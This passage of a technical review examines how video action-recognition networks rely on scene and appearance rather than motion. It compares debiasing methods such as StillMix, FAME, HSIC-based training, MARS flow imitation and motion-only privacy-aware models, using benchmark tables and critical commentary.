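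Li and colleagues, who made SCUBA and SCUFO, compared this method on Kinetics with several others, including Mixup, FAME and their own method, StillMix. Mixup, a standard training technique, blends two clips and their labels. FAME cuts out the moving foreground and puts it on other backgrounds.

| Network | Training | Ordinary clips | SCUBA (higher is better) | SCUFO (lower is better) | Real videos in unusual places (ARAS) |
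|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | Standard | 71.1% | 37.4% | 17.2% | 57.9% |
| TSM | Scene-adversarial | 70.0% | 37.0% | 16.6% | 55.1% |
| TSM | Mixup | 71.3% | 40.8% | 17.5% | 58.1% |
| TSM | FAME | 71.1% | 40.9% | 18.3% | 57.5% |
| TSM | StillMix | 71.3% | 40.5% | 5.2% | 59.7% |
| Swin-T | Standard | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% | 60.2% |
| Swin-T | Scene-adversarial | 72.2% | 42.3% | 21.5% | 60.3% |
| Swin-T | Mixup | 73.9% | 44.0% | 17.9% | 59.6% |
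| Swin-T | FAME | 73.8% | 48.8% | 21.3% | 60.4% |
| Swin-T | StillMix | 73.9% | 44.1% | 5.5% | 62.5% |

Scene-adversarial training lowered scores on ordinary clips by one to two points and did not clearly help elsewhere. On UCF101, it lowered TSM's SCUBA score from 25.6% to 19.9%. A simple classifier using features that TSM had learned from Kinetics scored 63.8% on HMDB51 after scene-adversarial training, compared with 66.7% after standard training. But Li and colleagues were testing a rival method on networks they chose, with only one training run on Kinetics. The poor results may partly reflect how they adapted the method.

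FAME raised both networks' SCUBA scores, but also their SCUFO scores. Li and colleagues suggest that FAME worked partly by making the networks rely more on what the person looks like. Their Kinetics results hardly support this. Of the SCUBA clips that Swin-T recognised, it still recognised 38% when they were frozen, both after standard training and after FAME. But on HMDB51, this share rose from 37% after standard training to 42% after FAME.

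### Mixing still frames into videos

StillMix does not need to know which part of a frame is misleading. An image network first learns to predict actions from single frames, and the program collects the frames on which it is most confident. During training, the program picks one of these frames, $z$, and blends it into every frame $x_t$ of another clip:

$$\tilde{x}_t=\lambda x_t+(1-\lambda)z$$

The clip keeps its original label. A golf course may therefore appear faintly behind a violinist in one clip and a swimmer in another, so it becomes a less reliable clue to "golf". The motion is still there, because the still frame cancels out between neighbouring frames:

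$$\tilde{x}_{t+1}-\tilde{x}_t=\lambda(x_{t+1}-x_t)$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.6, all changes are 60% as strong as before.

StillMix left accuracy on ordinary Kinetics clips almost unchanged and greatly reduced the SCUFO scores. The share of clips that TSM got right on SCUBA but wrong on SCUFO rose by 13.3 points, from 22.8% to 36.1%. Only 3.1 of those points came from recognising more of the moving clips, and the other 10.2 came from failing on more of the frozen ones.

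The improvement is less impressive than it looks because a frozen clip closely resembles the still material that StillMix teaches a network to disregard. The network may have learned to ignore anything motionless but continue to recognise a violin that moves with its player. Results on real videos in unusual places are more convincing, but the gains were only 1.8 points for TSM and 2.3 for Swin-T.

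On Kinetics, Mixup improved the SCUBA scores about as much as StillMix did, so any kind of blending may help a network cope with new backgrounds. StillMix was clearly better on smaller datasets. On HMDB51, it raised TSM's SCUBA score from 38.0% to 48.2%, while Mixup raised it to 39.8%.

The method of choosing still frames mattered little. When Li and colleagues picked frames at random instead of using the image network, the share of clips classified correctly on SCUBA and incorrectly on SCUFO fell by 0.1 to 2.5 points. The image network adds about 8% to training time. On Something-Something, where motion matters more, StillMix raised TSM's ordinary accuracy by 1.2 points.

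### Separating static from dynamic features

Kobayashi and colleagues combined a scene penalty with a second network that is meant to rely on appearance. The main network is TimeSformer. The static network is either an image transformer, whose results the program averages over the frames, or another TimeSformer that receives shuffled or frozen clips. Training pushes the main network's features $f_d$ to be statistically independent of the static network's features $f_s$:

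$$L_a-\beta L_s+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(f_s,f_d)$$

HSIC measures the dependence between two sets of features. It is high when clips that are similar in one set also tend to be similar in the other. Unlike the main network, the static network is trained to increase HSIC, so that it keeps finding appearance information that remains in the main network. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* had earlier used a deliberately biased network to debias another, and tested the debiased network on clips of people miming ten Kinetics actions.

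The table shows results on the 32 Kinetics classes for which people need the order of the frames to recognize the action. Where the scene penalty was used, it began halfway through training.

| Training | Ordinary clips | Share of accuracy kept without the person | Random background: person's label | Random background: background's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network alone | 80.9% | 77.0% | 9.6% | 36.3% |
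| With image transformer | 76.8% | 73.5% | 16.1% | 33.7% |
| With image transformer and scene penalty | 78.0% | 71.7% | 14.4% | 31.8% |
| With altered clips | 74.5% | 70.4% | 16.1% | 30.7% |
| With altered clips and scene penalty | 73.9% | 66.5% | 14.6% | 29.4% |

All versions reduced the reliance on the background, but each lost at least 2.9 points on ordinary clips. The scene penalty made the network predict the background's label less often, but it also made the network predict the person's label slightly less often, so it did not help the network recognise the person's action.

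On all of UCF101, the last version in the table lowered accuracy only from 91.8% to 91.6%, while the share of swapped clips given the person's label rose from 19.6% to 25.5%. The same version without the scene penalty did about as well. Accuracy fell more on the 32 Kinetics classes, perhaps partly because TimeSformer had already trained on Kinetics and so had learned appearance cues that work well for those classes.

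Kobayashi and colleagues also tested two small subsets of UCF101, one with classes that need temporal information and one with classes that don't. Accuracy improved in only five of the 12 results they report, although they write that it also improved on these subsets. Their measure of independence is a poor guide to bias. On the Kinetics classes, the version with the most independent features still kept 73.5% of its accuracy when the person was missing.

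### A frame network that imitates a flow network

A different approach is to reward the use of motion instead of penalising appearance. Crasto, Weinzaepfel and colleagues, in *MARS*, trained a 3D network on ordinary frames to produce the same internal features as a network trained on optical flow. They first trained the flow network and fixed its weights. The frame network then minimised

$$L=L_a+\alpha\lVert f_{\mathrm{frames}}-f_{\mathrm{flow}}\rVert^2$$

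where the two $f$ are the features just before each network's final layer. With $\alpha=0$, this is standard training. A larger $\alpha$ makes the imitation more important, and Crasto and colleagues used 50.

| Network | Kinetics | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|
| Frames, standard training | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| Optical flow | 65.6% | 75.9% |
| MARS (frames only when in use) | 72.7% | 80.1% |

MARS doesn't need optical flow after training, and is about 100 times faster than a two-stream network that computes flow with a classical algorithm. Unlike the methods that penalise appearance, it improved accuracy on ordinary clips, though only slightly on Kinetics.

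MARS and the standard frame network have the same architecture and the same kind of input. The architecture can therefore extract useful information that it doesn't learn to extract from labels alone, which supports Byvshev and colleagues' conclusion. But that information may not be motion, because MARS might partly predict the flow features from what a person and a place look like. Huang and colleagues showed that a network can generate plausible movement from a still frame. Training one network to imitate another can also help for reasons unrelated to motion. Tests on reversed clips or moving noise would better show whether MARS relies on movement.

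### Why optical flow helps even when motion doesn't

Optical flow is largely indifferent to colour and texture. A simple flow algorithm looks for a displacement $\mathbf{d}$ that takes a pixel to one of the same brightness in the next frame:

$$I(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{d},t+1)=I(\mathbf{x},t)$$

If we recolour the whole video by applying a function $h$ to every pixel, then $h(I(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{d},t+1))=h(I(\mathbf{x},t))$, so the same displacement still fits. This is why false colours barely affected the accuracy of Sevilla-Lara and colleagues' flow network but greatly reduced that of the frame network. However, a recolouring that makes an arm and the wall behind it look the same also hides the arm's movement.

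A flow network doesn't receive colour, so it doesn't have to learn from examples, as a frame network does, that the colour of a sleeve doesn't matter. It could generalise better from the same number of clips even if it used the flow only to find the outline of the moving arm. MARS could benefit in the same way, since its features imitate those of a flow network and so should also depend less on colour and texture.

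### Recognisers that receive only motion

Hospitals and care homes may want to recognise actions without recording what people look like. For this purpose, Benschop, van Gemert and colleagues (2026), in *Motion representations for privacy-aware cross-domain action recognition*, trained I3D on Kinetics using only optical flow. A second version also received motion history images, in which a pixel is set to 25 when it changes and loses 1 in every later frame without a change, so pixels that changed more recently are brighter.

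They tested the network on other datasets, both without further training and after training its final layers on 8 or 16 clips per action. The table compares the flow-only version with R(2+1)D, a 3D network that receives ordinary frames.

| Training clips per action | HMDB51, frames | HMDB51, flow | UCF101, frames | UCF101, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5% | 30.7% | 44.5% | 52.2% |
| 8 | 40.3% | 48.1% | 71.7% | 77.6% |
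| 16 | 49.7% | 50.2% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The flow network leads by about eight points in the first row but has no lead in the last. This would be expected if flow helps mainly by removing irrelevant variation, which is most useful when examples are scarce. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the networks differ and the frame results in the first row come from an older study that used another training method. Benschop and colleagues say their motion-only models outperform the frame network, but with 16 clips per action on UCF101, only the version with motion history images does, scoring 83.7%.

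Flow also did well when the training and test videos came from different datasets. Benschop and colleagues used 12 actions that HMDB51 and UCF101 share. They trained the networks on one dataset and adapted them to unlabelled videos from the other. When trained on HMDB51 and tested on UCF101, the flow network scored 91.6% and the frame network 85.5%. In the other direction, they scored 82.8% and 76.2%.

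Optical flow without the frames still contains some personal information. Benschop and colleagues trained classifiers to predict personal attributes from 515 annotated videos, and scored them with F1, where 1 is perfect. For skin colour, an image transformer given ordinary frames scored 0.36 and I3D given flow scored 0.20, close to the 0.16 for always naming the most common category. For gender, the scores were much closer, at 0.38 and 0.33, possibly in part because flow preserves the body's outline.

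### Larger models trained without action labels

Self-supervised video models first learn by predicting hidden parts of a video, so this stage of training can't teach them that a violin goes with the label "playing violin". But it can still encourage them to rely on appearance. *SemanticMoments* argues that what a thing looks like usually stays the same from frame to frame, so the easiest way for a model to predict well is to track its appearance.

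The evidence on recent models is mixed. The frozen features of *V-JEPA 2* do well on motion tasks, but VideoMAEv2, whose initial training was also self-supervised, came to rely on basketball players' jerseys after further training on ordinary clips. The labels and clips used in the last stage of training can therefore make a model rely strongly on appearance.

*Punching Bag vs. Punching Person* (Abdullah, Claypoole and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 recent models recognise a familiar kind of movement in a new context. A model that has learned "punching" from other examples, for instance, has to recognise somebody punching a person. The multimodal models lost accuracy on unfamiliar variants in all three datasets, one of them synthetic. Some errors occurred because models did not use all the frames or their order. Attention maps for one model, EZ-CLIP, highlighted objects named in the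 captions, such as a goat or candles.

These losses cannot all be attributed to appearance, because people may also move differently when they punch a person instead of a bag. Still, *Punching Bag vs. Punching Person* shows that recent models have not solved the practical problem. One could test whether self-supervised training reduces static bias by running SCUBA and SCUFO on *V-JEPA 2* with a classifier trained on Kinetics, and on the same architecture trained on Kinetics labels from the start.

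### When appearance is a legitimate cue

Many of the associations a network learns from appearance are true. People usually do swim in pools, and a bow and a violin are good evidence that somebody is playing the violin. In tests by Benschop and colleagues, CLIP labelled 41.5% of HMDB51 clips and 64.1% of UCF101 clips correctly from the middle frame alone, without training on either dataset. The flow network scored 30.7% and 52.2%. CLIP had learned from far more data, so this doesn't show that appearance is the better cue, but a user who only wants the right label would choose CLIP. Benschop and colleagues do not argue that motion should replace ordinary video everywhere.

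Relying on the scene can be the best strategy even when movement is also informative. Suppose a network has to choose between two equally common actions. The scene indicates the right one in 90% of clips and the movement in 75%, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the scene's label and 3 to 1 in favour of the movement's, so the scene's label is three times as likely to be right. A network that combines both cues optimally will therefore always choose the scene's label and be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% if it used only the movement.

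The same network would look badly biased in a test with swapped backgrounds. If the new scene matches the action in only half the clips, the network that relies on the scene will score 50%, while one that uses only movement will still score 75%. The movement-only network is the better choice wherever the scene matches the action in fewer than 75% of clips. A care home might be such a place, because residents eat, exercise and fall in the same room.
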